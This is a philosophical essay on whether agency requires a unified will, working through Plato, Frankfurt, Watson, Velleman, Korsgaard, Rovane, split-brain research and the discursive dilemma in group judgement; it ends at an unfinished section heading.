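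It is hard to deny that such a man acts, since he really does refuse the wine when he is on a diet. He has some unity at any given moment but very little over time, like Korsgaard's student Jeremy, except that this man's distractions last a lifetime. His conviction that all pleasures deserve equal honour does stay the same, and Bobonich attributes it to his reason. But the conviction gives him no grounds for finishing on Tuesday what he began on Monday.

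The tyrannical man seems to have what the democratic man lacks, because a single *erōs*, or lust, rules him. Johnstone argues that this lust is a persistent desire for as much bodily pleasure in general as possible, by any means, though other scholars have taken it to be a lust for sex or for power. The man starts with feasts, parties and girlfriends. When his money runs out he steals, first from his parents and then from strangers and temples, and he spends the proceeds immediately. Few such men become political tyrants, and those who do want power only for the pleasures it brings. Johnstone compares the tyrannical man to an addict who turns to crime to pay for a drug.

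For Plato, a single dominant aim is not enough to unify a soul. The tyrannical man in the *Republic* has such an aim, yet Plato ranks him as the least unified. Socrates says that a tyrannised soul, taken as a whole, will "least do what it wishes", so it must wish for something other than what its lust demands. Earlier, Socrates says that everyone pursues the good and does everything for its sake. On this view, the tyrannical man also wants what is really good for him, but his lust keeps him from getting it.

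That answer is hard to reconcile with Brown's principle that reason comes to adopt the aims of whichever part is strongest. If the tyrannical man's reason has decided that pleasure is his good, and his spirit takes pride in getting it, no part of him objects. Plato could reply that a desire for ever more pleasure will always leave the man's other desires unsatisfied, so the agreement cannot last. This is plausible for most addicts, but a claim about how people usually turn out doesn't rule out a contented exception. Plato could also say that the man isn't unified because the wrong part rules. But then he no longer uses "unified" to mean only that someone's motives work together, since the contented tyrant's motives would do that. Anyone who doubts that reason has a natural right to rule will find it hard to say why the tyrant is less unified than the philosopher.

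## Frankfurt on endorsed desires and the divided will

Harry Frankfurt set out his theory of the will in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. The theory gives no part of the mind a natural right to rule. A man governed by lust has a will of his own if he wants the lust to govern him, and lacks one if he wishes it didn't. The paper is mainly about personhood and free will, but it also explains how a desire can belong to a person in a stronger sense than merely occurring in her. Frankfurt revised that explanation for more than thirty years.

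### Desires about desires

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it, such as a smoker's desire to light a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as the smoker's desire to stop wanting cigarettes. Frankfurt thinks that many animals have first-order desires but that only humans seem to have second-order ones. He uses "will" narrowly to mean the desire that moves someone "all the way to action". A person's will can therefore differ from her intention, as when she intends to quit smoking but a craving moves her to light a cigarette.

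Some second-order desires are desires to have a desire without acting on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to desire the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly arrange things so that he couldn't. A man who wants to concentrate on his work may also want that desire to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt calls this second kind of second-order desire a second-order volition. The smoker who has told herself all morning that she is finished with smoking has one too.

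Frankfurt calls an agent with first-order desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton". All nonhuman animals that have desires are wantons, and so are very young children and perhaps some adults. A wanton may reason well about how to get what he wants, and he may put off satisfying one desire because of another. But he doesn't care which of his desires moves him, so for Frankfurt he is not a person.

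### Three addicts

Frankfurt compares three drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to win. By forming this volition, he identifies with the desire to refrain, which makes it more truly his own, and withdraws from the craving. He can then meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, even though the craving is literally his.

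The wanton addict may have the same two desires, a craving for the drug and, perhaps through conditioning, an aversion to it. But he doesn't care which desire prevails, so he can neither win nor lose the struggle.

The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive his craving if it began to fade. The craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to, so Frankfurt denies that his will is free. He nevertheless takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it, because he has the will he wants. For Frankfurt, this agreement between his desires at the two levels is enough to make the action his own.

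Minimal agency does not require a unified will on this account, because wantons are agents by definition and their desires can conflict with nothing to unify them. Frankfurt's lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005) give the example of an insect that flies somewhere harder to reach when someone tries to swat it. It keeps adjusting its movements as circumstances change, so it behaves intelligently without reasoning. In 1971 Frankfurt allowed that some animals seem to deliberate and make decisions. But by 2004, when he gave the lectures, he thought that making up one's mind is something a mind does to itself, so no creature could make a decision unless it could step back from its desires.

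The unwilling addict is harder to classify. He does something he wants to do, but Frankfurt describes him as a helpless bystander to the forces that move him. He seems to have minimal but not full agency. The smoker is like him only if her craving was too strong for her to resist. If she could have resisted it, she was not a bystander, and she may have briefly identified with the craving.

Frankfurt does make one strict demand for unity, at the second level. Suppose the smoker would also like to be a carefree person who smokes whenever she feels like it, so she half wants her desire to quit to win and half wants the craving to win. Until she settles this, she has no second-order volition. Frankfurt writes that such a conflict, if severe enough to stop someone from identifying with any of his desires, "destroys him as a person". Either he can't act at all, or his will operates without his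 participation. A person's first-order desires can therefore conflict to any degree, provided he identifies with one of them.

### What makes the higher desire one's own

The smoker's second-order volition is supposed to explain why the desire to quit is really hers. But a volition is only another desire, and she could be as detached from it as she is from the craving. Perhaps she wants the desire to quit to win only because her mother told her for twenty years that smoking was disgusting, and she resents her mother's influence. If it takes a third-order desire to make the second-order one hers, the same question arises about the third, and so on. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why someone couldn't be a wanton about her second-order desires. He argues that adding them to the conflict just increases the number of competing desires.

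Frankfurt had anticipated this regress. He wrote in 1971 that when someone identifies "decisively" with a first-order desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no question about whether she wants to want it. Watson answers that this cuts the series off arbitrarily, unless the commitment itself is what ends it. In that case, she could commit herself directly to a course of action, such as quitting, and the higher-order desires would be unnecessary.

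Another problem is where the higher desires come from. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson suggests that the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them to like their lives, might have second-order volitions that work perfectly. He admits that his own theory faces the same problem. Frankfurt doesn't consider it a problem, because he thinks people make their motives their own by taking responsibility for them, whatever their history. He allows that if someone deliberately turns another person into a willing addict, both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. His position is consistent, but it implies that a person's will can be completely unified even if someone else created it.

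### Wanting and valuing

Watson, following Plato, holds that a desire's authority depends on its source, not its rank. He describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Neither sees any value in the act, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. To value something, in Watson's sense, is to judge it good, and this judgement brings a desire with it. But appetites and emotions can produce desires whatever the person judges.

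Watson distinguishes a person's valuational system from her motivational system. Her valuational system is the set of values that, combined with her factual beliefs, yields her judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is whatever actually moves her. She acts freely when the considerations that determine her judgement also determine her action. Since nobody manages this all the time, Watson concludes that human beings are only "more or less free agents, typically less". This conclusion is close to the graded form of the unity thesis, although it concerns freedom and not agency as such.

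Watson can also explain why values have authority. A person can reject one of her values only on the basis of others that she keeps, so she can't step back from all of them and still have a point of view. Watson accepts that people's values still conflict in ways they can't resolve. But he is inclined to think that a person who is divided severely enough between standpoints has no standpoint at all.

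Watson is right that a desire's rank alone gives it no authority, but it is less clear that valuing does. He grants that people can absorb attitudes that sound like values, such as a horror of divorce, and keep them after they stop seeing any justification for them. He picks out a person's real values by the principles and ends she would state in a cool and honest moment.

But people also stand behind things they don't judge to be especially good. Frankfurt points out that parents love children in whom they see no particular merit, and that everyone recognises many things as valuable without taking any interest in them. A man might think medical research far more worthwhile than playing the banjo, yet happily spend all his evenings playing it. Watson could say that the man judges the banjo best for him, but that judgement seems to follow from what he cares about, not the other way round.

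### From decision to satisfaction

Frankfurt later conceded that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, traces his attempts to improve on it. In 1987 Frankfurt compared making such a commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking her answer forever, but she doesn't stop arbitrarily if she stops because her results agree and she expects any further ones to agree too. Similarly, someone can decide which desire she wants to act on if she finds no conflict about it and expects to find none. Frankfurt held that this decision makes the desire fully her own.

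Peeters objects that this would require people to inspect their motives obsessively. That seems unfair, since Frankfurt thinks people normally identify with their motives, usually without noticing. The analogy has a more serious weakness. A sum has a right answer, and the woman's repeated results are evidence of it. For Frankfurt, nothing comparable determines which desire she should side with, because things are important to people only because of what they care about. A person can also feel detached from a decision, since it is one more event in her mind. By Thursday, the resolution the smoker made on Monday might seem to her like somebody else's.

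In 1992 Frankfurt analysed identification as satisfaction, a state of the whole mind "constituted just by the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". The smoker identifies with her desire to quit if she wants it to move her and has no inclination to change that. This ends the regress of higher-order desires, because an absence is not a further desire that needs endorsing. A cat also has no inclination to alter its desires, so Frankfurt added that the absence must come from the person's appreciation of her own condition.

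A problem with Frankfurt's 1992 definition of satisfaction is that resignation can meet it. Suppose a smoker has failed to quit six times and no longer tries. If she would still take a pill that removed the craving, she has a tendency to change and isn't satisfied. But she might be so worn down that she wouldn't take the pill. She would then fully understand her condition and have no inclination to change it, so by that definition she would be satisfied with being a smoker.

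Satisfaction as Frankfurt defines it includes thorough resignation, and he seems willing to accept this. In the 2004 lectures he says that people can consent to their motives "in weary resignation" as well as with approval, and he borrows from Spinoza the idea of acquiescence to oneself, which need not be enthusiastic. His account of caring still lets us distinguish resignation from approval, because to care about something, a person must also want to go on wanting it. Someone may be quite willing to act on an idle desire to flick away a crumb, but she doesn't care about it if she wouldn't mind the desire vanishing. The willing addict cares about his drug because he would try to revive a fading craving, whereas the worn-out smoker would let hers fade.

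Peeters also objects that satisfaction is too passive to fit Frankfurt's own view of persons as active, and the example of the worn-out smoker supports this objection. Her will isn't divided, but she hardly seems to act fully as herself, so unity in this sense is not sufficient for full agency. To explain what she lacks, Frankfurt needs caring, or something like the policies Bratman later uses to repair the hierarchical account.

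### Wholeheartedness and ambivalence

Frankfurt calls a person's will "wholehearted" if the person is not divided about which motives to endorse. A wholehearted person can still have conflicting desires. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a man wants to congratulate an acquaintance on a success and notices that he also wants, out of spite, to injure him. If he sides firmly with the first desire and gives the second no place among his reasons, he is wholehearted, even if the spite remains. The conflict is then between the man and his spiteful desire, rather than between his two desires. Velleman (2002), in *Identification and Identity*, quotes Frankfurt's description of the rejected desire as "extruded entirely as an outlaw".

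Someone is ambivalent if she stands behind both of two conflicting motives. Frankfurt calls ambivalence a disease of the will, and compares making up one's mind to the way a body heals itself. He later connected ambivalence with survival, arguing that the things a person can't help caring about make her who she is, so she can cease to exist by betraying one of them. His example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who had to choose between his daughter's life and his army. Frankfurt thinks the conflict destroys Agamemnon, and that tragedies of this sort rarely have sequels. Velleman replies that Agamemnon's tragedy does have a sequel, in which he goes home and his wife murders him, and that the legend would lose much of its power if the man who sacrificed their daughter no longer existed by then.

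The ideal is more plausible without the claim about survival, because people ought to be of one mind about some things. Frankfurt imagines having a sudden desire to kill the son he loves. He says it would be preposterous to insist that this desire gave him a weak reason to kill him, which stronger reasons outweighed. There would also be something wrong with a man who had to deliberate about whether to destroy the world to save his finger from a scratch, even if he decided against it.

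It doesn't follow that people ought to be of one mind about everything. Suppose a woman has to choose between a job abroad that she has worked towards for years and staying near her ill father. She takes the job. If she boards the plane without feeling any pull to stay, her will is unified, but she has lost sight of something that still matters. Some philosophers conclude that wholeheartedness can itself be a defect, because a will that works well responds to the reasons on both sides. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, argue that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's wellbeing. Lippitt (2015), in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*, finds an ambivalence in one important kind of forgiveness that wholeheartedness can't easily accommodate.

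Frankfurt's best reply is that the woman can feel drawn to stay without being ambivalent. He distinguishes outlawing a desire from accepting it and ranking it lower. She can treat her wish to stay as a real reason, regret what she is giving up, and still be settled on leaving. This reply accounts for regret, but not for a case in which she thinks as carefully as she can and still can't rank the two desires. She may have to decide anyway because the job won't wait, and the decision is still hers even if she remains ambivalent on the plane. Razinsky (2020), in *Defeated Ambivalence*, argues that the opposed sides of an ambivalence are rationally connected and can jointly shape what a person does. The woman might, for instance, take the job for a year and fly home every month.

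Velleman gives a better argument for unity in another essay, *Willing the Law*. He describes a person who aspires to wealth and success but also wants a simple life of reflection. This person may be good at weighing reasons, perhaps unusually good after long practice with hard choices, but his projects keep giving him reasons he can't reconcile. Someone with conflicting evidence about the world is merely unlucky, but this man can change his projects over time, and Velleman thinks he is open to criticism if he doesn't. The argument supports the ideal form of the unity thesis, since the man still deliberates and acts, and his conflict only makes this harder. It also applies better to projects than to feelings, because not all feelings need to be acted on.

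### The Rat Man

Velleman's main objection to wholeheartedness concerns feelings. Freud's patient the Rat Man loved his father and also violently hated him. He would do something and then undo it, or think something and then contradict it. Freud attributed these symptoms to a split between a loving self and a hating one. This explanation makes ambivalence look much like a disease.

Velleman argues that the Rat Man became ill because he responded to his ambivalence by acknowledging his love and treating his hatred as foreign. He insisted that his thoughts of harm coming to his father were only "trains of thought" and not wishes, and he directed his hostility at other people, including Freud, and at himself. Since the two emotions never mixed, neither could moderate the other. Velleman concludes that the man suffered from "something like Frankfurt's cure" and that he should have accepted that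 he was ambivalent about his father, as most people are about their parents. Velleman suspects that wholeheartedness appeals to people largely because they fear their own mixed emotions.

According to Peeters, Frankfurt replied in 2002 that repression hides a desire in the unconscious, but that identifying with one desire against another does not require this. The unwilling addict, for example, is well aware that he wants the drug. This is a good reply, but Frankfurt weakened it two years later by saying that people put up "barriers of repression and inhibition" against unacceptable desires, sometimes without being aware of it. The reply also does not fully meet the objection, because the Rat Man was conscious of most of his hostile thoughts but failed to recognise them as his own hostility.

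A single patient, whom we know through Freud's interpretation, can't show that disowning a motive generally makes people ill. Velleman says he needs only the commonsense view that we should let anger with someone we love mix with our other feelings towards them. This is plausible for anger with a father, which may contain a fair complaint, but much less plausible for the urge to drown a child. A mother who has that urge should admit it to herself, and perhaps to a doctor, but she has no reason to give it any weight in deciding what to do. Frankfurt's cure suits desires like hers, but not the mixed emotions of an ordinary family.

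### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has been taught that helping a slave escape is stealing, and he believes it. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he tries to tell them the truth, finds he can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong. Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves moral credit because he was responding to Jim's humanity, even though he didn't recognise it as a reason.

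Huck is a problem for anyone who thinks that a motive becomes a person's own when he endorses it. He sides with his motive to hand Jim over but lies to protect him, so by Frankfurt's original test he resembles the unwilling addict. By Watson's test he acts unfreely, since he judges one thing best and does another. Yet his lie seems to express who he is better than his opinions do. Watson could say that Huck only absorbed his views about slavery from his upbringing, as other people absorb a horror of divorce. But Huck would probably defend those views in a cool and honest moment, and that is Watson's test for what a person values.

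Frankfurt's later work suggests a better reply. In the 2004 lectures he observes that someone may think an action is appropriate, or even mandatory, and then find that he can't do it. Elsewhere he gives the example of a mother who can't bring herself to give up her child. Frankfurt traces such limits to what people can't help caring about, so Huck's will could be to help Jim even though he agrees with the slave owners.

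However, as Velleman explains, Frankfurt counts an inability as the person's own only if the person endorses the motive behind it, since otherwise it might be just a compulsion. Huck doesn't endorse his motive. He comes closest afterwards, when he reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and resolves in future to do "whichever come handiest at the time". That may be the weary kind of acceptance that Frankfurt allows, but it comes too late to explain why the lie was Huck's own.

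If Huck acts as himself with a divided will, the strict form of the unity thesis is false of full agency as well as of minimal agency. At most, a defender could keep Watson's suggestion that someone with a severe enough split has no standpoint to act from. The graded form is little more plausible, because Huck's lie is no less his own than telling the truth would have been. He may still lack self-governed agency, since he violated the standards he would defend. For full agency, only a modest version of the ideal form is still defensible. People are usually better off if they can settle what to do and keep their projects from defeating one another, but they need not disown every motive they decide against.

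## Whether having one body makes a person one agent

Huck Finn was divided about Jim, but when two men asked about his raft, he had to give one answer. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard argues that people are unified agents because each of them has to act and has only one body to act with. She is responding to Derek Parfit, who thought that a person's existence consists only in the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected physical and mental events. On his view, no deeper fact makes someone identical to the person who will have her body in thirty years. Korsgaard is willing to suppose that he is right, but she argues that a person still has practical reasons to regard herself as the same agent as that future person.

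### The argument from one body

Korsgaard begins by asking what makes someone one person at a single moment, when she may be reading, tapping her foot and feeling thirsty all at once, and has ambitions and vices as well. Part of the answer is the need to act. If the two halves of your brain disagreed about what to do and each sent its own orders to your limbs, the two sides of your body would try to do different things. Neither half would achieve anything until they reached some agreement.

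The other part is the standpoint of deliberation, from which a person sees herself as choosing among her desires. To choose among them, Korsgaard adds, the person needs a principle that she regards as her own and that gives her reasons for her choice. The strength of a desire can be one of those reasons, but only if she counts it as one.

The need to act supports a much weaker conclusion than the standpoint does. The smoker's conflict ended in one movement, but that doesn't show she chose by any principle. Two dogs on a shared lead also end up going one way, though they remain separate agents.

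Korsgaard bases her argument for unity over time on the kinds of things people choose to do. Careers and friendships take years, and there is little point in exercising for your health unless you expect to be around later. Korsgaard thinks it is misleading to picture a series of agents who occupy one body and need each other's help, as a first-year medical student needs somebody to sit her finals. That picture assumes that the present agent has her own reasons before she takes up any project. A woman who thinks of herself as training to be a doctor already identifies with her future. Korsgaard concludes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead."

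Korsgaard's argument works well for the medical student, but less well for someone like Plato's democratic man, whose projects rarely last beyond the evening. It gives him a reason to be one agent that day, but little reason to be the same agent next year.

### Why the conclusion is practical

Following Kant, Korsgaard distinguishes two standpoints that people can take on themselves. They treat their actions as events with causes when they explain and predict behaviour, but they have to regard themselves as choosing when they decide what to do. The unity she defends belongs to the second standpoint, so it doesn't require a soul or any other entity behind a person's experiences.

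Parfit compares a person to a nation, which consists only of its citizens and their life together on a territory. Korsgaard prefers to compare a person to a state. People with a common history and territory become a state when they adopt a way of resolving conflicts, making decisions and planning together. They then have good reason to treat some decisions as the state's own, even though the state doesn't exist apart from them.

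Korsgaard holds that the unit of action is a human body only "given the technology we have now". Thomas Nagel imagined a society that replicates everyone over thirty in new matter once a year, which stops them ageing. A "series-person", as he called the result, would go through many bodies but could still finish a novel or stay married, and Korsgaard would count it as one person. She says the example leaves her argument intact, because the need to act and live would remain. But it shows that the body matters to her only as the means by which people now carry on a life. She also accepts that groups can be agents, so some agents already have many bodies.

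*Experience, Agency, and Personal Identity* (2005) doubts that agency alone can explain personal identity, which still seems to require unity of consciousness. Korsgaard answers that unity of consciousness is itself a kind of practical unity, the ability to coordinate activities such as looking, thinking and moving. People whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated are therefore an important test of her view.

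### Split brains

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Afterwards, most patients behave normally in everyday life and say they feel unchanged. Korsgaard compares their hemispheres to a married couple who share a home and, with luck, communicate. For instance, if the left hemisphere turns the neck, the right one senses the pull and both eyes follow. But she also mentions a patient who reached out to hug his wife with one arm and tried to fend her off with the other.

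In the classic experiments, researchers showed a picture or word to one side of where the patient was looking, so that only the opposite hemisphere received it. The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, while the right hemisphere controls the left hand. Patients could name a picture on the right, but when it appeared on the left, they said they had seen nothing, even though they could pick out the object with their left hand. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient known as Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but had no idea why.

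Joe's case exposes a gap in the argument from one body. He could draw the hat and deny having seen anything because drawing and talking use different parts of the body. Having one body requires conflicting motives to be resolved only when they would direct the same movement.

Pinto and colleagues challenged the classic findings in *Split brain* (2017). In five experiments, two patients reported where or what a shape or picture was by pointing with either hand or by speaking. The patients could not compare items on opposite sides of the visual field, so their perception seemed split. But they performed well above chance throughout it, and it made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words. The researchers concluded that the surgery divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

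*Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues, 2023) reports a later study of one of these patients, DDC. Two shapes appeared for 0.12 seconds, and he said whether they were the same. He did better than chance when both were on one side but not when they were on opposite sides. Even so, he was highly confident in 52 per cent of the opposite-side trials, compared with 21 per cent of the same-side trials. In a second experiment, the shape and the instruction for what to do with it appeared one after the other, and in that case he could combine information from the two sides. DDC sounds like one person who misjudges his own eyesight. But he gave his same-or-different answers aloud, so someone who believes in two agents could say that only one of them was talking.

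In *Unifying control over the body* (2018), Volz, Hillyard and colleagues propose that the hemispheres pass each other cues, perhaps through tiny movements of the eyes or face. An earlier patient, LB, could name numbers from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took longer for larger numbers. He admitted that he counted silently until one number "stood out". Volz and colleagues point out that Pinto's team did not report reaction times for the spoken answers, which might have revealed a similar trick. They also cite a visual search task that patients did about twice as fast when the display was divided between the two sides, an advantage that people with intact brains didn't have. The two camps even disagree about what the 2017 experiments found. Volz and colleagues say that DDC could report where an item was through the "wrong" hemisphere, but not what it was.

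De Haan and colleagues, who include members of both camps, agree in the 2020 review that perception is largely split and that control of action seems unified under certain conditions. They add that this could be because two agents synchronise their behaviour or because one agent receives unintegrated information, and that the evidence does not show which.

A newer study found much less unity. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and a fourth, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it. In one test the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other. BT was right in every trial. The other three were right in 36 of 38 trials with the same hand but in only 7 of 41 with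 the other hand, although one patient accounted for 30 of those 41 trials.

Bekir and colleagues conclude that the small remnant can keep the hemispheres working together, and that the other three patients show no sign of the unified control that Pinto's team reported. But they tested those three between 6 and 34 months after surgery, and BT nearly six years after. Pinto's patients also had many years to adapt. Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks*, raises the possibility that the split is real but temporary, in which case both sets of results could be correct.

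Even perfect coordination would not show that a split-brain patient is one agent. Two people in a three-legged race must coordinate every step, and we still count two runners. Korsgaard can accept this, because she says two people who communicate can become a single agent for a given activity. But if so, the patient might be one agent when he makes breakfast and two in the laboratory, and having one body would not guarantee that he is one agent.

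### Agents larger and smaller than a human being

Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, thinks that Korsgaard was wrong to draw the boundaries of agents around bodies. She thinks an agent exists wherever a set of thoughts and actions falls under a commitment to rational unity, which is a commitment to resolve conflicts among one's beliefs, accept what they imply, and rank one's options consistently. An agent tries to work out what would be best given everything within its point of view. It can fall short of these standards and still be committed to them, as long as it treats its failures as grounds for self-criticism. A smoker who reproaches herself for smoking may therefore be one agent, even though her will is divided.

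According to Rovane, which thoughts belong to a point of view depends on which projects give a reason to consider them together. Her main example is a philosophy department that has to design a PhD curriculum. If its members just vote, they can only tell a student who asks why a course is required that the vote went that way. So they pool whatever thoughts bear on the curriculum and reason from all of them. Rovane holds that the department is then an agent. Each professor also has a marriage, a career and other projects, and reasons about these from a separate point of view that excludes the department's thoughts. Rovane describes the agent with that point of view as "somewhat smaller than human size".

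Rovane concedes that keeping your balance and coordinating your hands require a unified system of control, but other animals have that without any commitment to rational unity. She thinks a woman's ability to raise her arm at will matters less than her ability to decide to give a paper next January, remember the decision when January comes, and treat it as a reason to go. This is a good objection to deriving a single point of view from a single body, since the two dogs on the lead have to manage bodily control too, and can do so without sharing any reasons.

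It is harder to believe that the professor contains two agents. Suppose the curriculum meeting is still going at half past four and she has to collect her daughter at five. The department's reasons favor staying, and her family's favor leaving. If she weighs them against each other, she is reasoning from a point of view that includes both, and the agent with that point of view is the whole human being. Rovane could reply that the professor might follow a timetable without weighing anything, but someone had to weigh those reasons to draw up the timetable. So having one body does not guarantee that a person has one point of view, but it regularly gives her a reason to form one.

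Rovane also argues that someone can support a project without making it her own. Helping a child to master ballet doesn't give a parent a reason to master it herself. But unlike the parent, who doesn't dance, the professor takes part in the project by helping to write the curriculum. She may set her private concerns aside while she writes, much as a judge ignores her own opinion of a law, and she can have her own reasons for doing so.

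### Dissociative identity disorder

According to Dorahy, Huntjens and colleagues, people with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, report a separate, relatively continuous sense of self in each identity state. This looks like a clearer case of several agents in one human than the professor does. On Rovane's account, though, the number of agents also depends on which thoughts the person tries to reconcile. Suppose that in one state a woman books a holiday, and in another she finds the receipt and cancels it. There may be two points of view if she treats the booking as a stranger's, but if she wonders what she could have been thinking, she is already trying to reason as one agent.

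Kennett and Matthews, in *The Unity and disunity of agency*, attribute to contemporary Kantians the claim that "effective agency" requires unity of purpose, both at a time and over time. The word "effective" matters because the woman succeeded in both booking and cancelling, but failed to go on holiday. Like Jeremy's wasted evening, her case does not support the strict form of the unity thesis.

*Dissociative Identity Disorder, Ambivalence, and Responsibility (2016)* argues that someone with the disorder is a single person with extreme ambivalence. Her deep needs conflict, she forms separate personalities in response, and she has delusions that some of her own states are not hers. The paper concludes that she does not meet the ordinary requirements for responsible agency. Tracing the personalities to one person's conflicting needs explains why they are not simply strangers to each other,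 though two agents could also have a common origin.

Courts have to reach a verdict on a defendant with dissociative identity disorder whether she is one agent or several. In *Identity, control and responsibility*, Kennett and Matthews report that some courts have acquitted such defendants. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Stephen Behnke would excuse her only if she was insane, and typically delusional, when she acted. A court could apply their rule without deciding how many agents she contains.

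### Three consistent members and an inconsistent group

If several people can form one agent, they need some way to turn their separate judgements into a single set. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2004) discusses a paradox that shows how majority voting can fail. Suppose the three members of a department agree that it should require a logic course if and only if students need logic and the department can teach it.

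| | Students need logic | The department can teach it | It should require logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (2–1) |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit had proved two years earlier that this problem extends beyond majority voting. Roughly, no procedure can guarantee consistent results if it accepts every consistent combination of views from the members, gives every member equal influence, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

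The department can avoid this problem by giving up the last condition. Pettit, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, compares two ways of doing so. The members could vote only on the conclusion, and the department would then not require logic. But it could not give students a good reason for this, because majorities believe that students need logic and that the department can teach it. Alternatively, the members could vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. The department would then require logic and could explain why, although two of its three members oppose the requirement.

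Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) gives an example in which three employees consider giving up some pay. A majority accepts each criterion for doing so, but every employee rejects one of them and therefore opposes the sacrifice. If the group bases its decision on the majority's view of each criterion, it will adopt a proposal that all its members reject.

Voting on the premises comes closest to making the department one agent in Rovane's sense, because its decision then follows from reasons it has accepted as a group. But the department also has to respect its earlier judgements when new questions come up, so one round of voting is not enough. The order of the questions can then change the outcome. If the members had first agreed that students need logic and voted against requiring it, they would have had to conclude, to stay consistent, that they couldn't teach it, which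 only Ben believes. So they need to be able to reopen an earlier judgement when it leads to a conclusion they can't accept. They also have to carry out what the department decides. If Ben quietly excuses his own students from logic, the department is not acting as one agent, even though its judgements are consistent.

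## Korsgaard's claim that acting is making oneself into one agent

Korsgaard thinks that a person with conflicting motives needs a procedure for deciding, as a department does when its members disagree. Her argument from one body showed that these motives have to reach some settlement, but the strongest motive may simply win. In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard (2009) tries to explain what makes a choice the person's own. She argues that people make themselves into single agents by choosing on principle, and that an action is good or bad according to how well it unifies the person who does it.

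The idea sounds paradoxical, since someone must already exist to do the making. Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, asks what would be left for later actions to do once the first one had created a self. Chappell reads Korsgaard as meaning maintenance as much as creation. A person remains one agent by continuing to choose on principle, as a giraffe remains a giraffe by living as giraffes do. Nobody has to identify a first principled choice, just as nobody can usually name the day a child could first read, because children learn to read gradually.

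### Combat and constitution

In *Autoconstitución en la ética de Platón y Kant*, the Spanish translation of her paper, Korsgaard (2022) contrasts two pictures of the mind. She finds one, which she calls the combat model, in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume reports that philosophers and ordinary people talk of a combat between reason and passion, and call someone virtuous when she sides with reason. He replies that there is no combat because reason isn't a force. Korsgaard thinks he should have questioned the model itself.

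Suppose the smoker's craving is one force and her resolution another, and the stronger of them moves her arm. Korsgaard would ask how her reaching for the packet then differs from a blush, which also results from something inside her. One could add that the smoker herself chooses between the two forces. But if she chooses by comparing their merits, she is already on the side of reason, and it is hard to see how she could ever choose the craving. If she doesn't compare them, she has no basis for choosing. The model also makes good and bad action oddly alike, because if passion overcomes people who act badly, then reason presumably overcomes people who act well.

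The comparison with blushing is a little unfair. On Davidson's theory, the desire and belief that cause the smoker to reach for the packet also show what appealed to her about doing so, whereas no such desire and belief explain a blush. The remaining part of Korsgaard's complaint is Velleman's objection that such causes could produce the movement without the smoker's taking part.

On the constitutional model, the parts of the soul have different jobs in one procedure. Appetite makes a proposal, reason accepts or rejects it, and spirit carries out the decision. In a city, the people might ask for roads, the rulers would decide whether to build them, and the officials under them would carry out the decision. Korsgaard points to Socrates' remark that when someone wants a thing, his soul assents to it as if in answer to a question. A thirsty man who drinks without hesitation has therefore both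 wanted the drink and agreed to have it, so his soul has parts even when they don't conflict.

Korsgaard finds the same procedure in Kant, where an inclination is again only a proposal until reason decides. A person is inclined towards something pleasant and works out what she could do to get it. If pleasure were a law for her, she would just do it. But Kant holds that a free will is subject only to laws it gives itself, so she asks whether she could make a law of doing this act for this end.

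For Korsgaard, a person identifies with her constitution, which gives reason the task of ruling for the good of the whole, and not with reason itself. Korsgaard supports this with Kant's theory of the state. Suppose that ninety-eight people out of a hundred want to decide matters by majority vote, and two want a man called Solomon to decide everything. The ninety-eight can't settle this by outvoting the two, because the dispute is about whether the majority should rule. Kant's solution is a republic, in which officials act only under a constitution and no person or majority rules directly. By analogy, a smoker whose reason simply suppressed the rest of her would only appear unified.

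### A citizen's act and the state's

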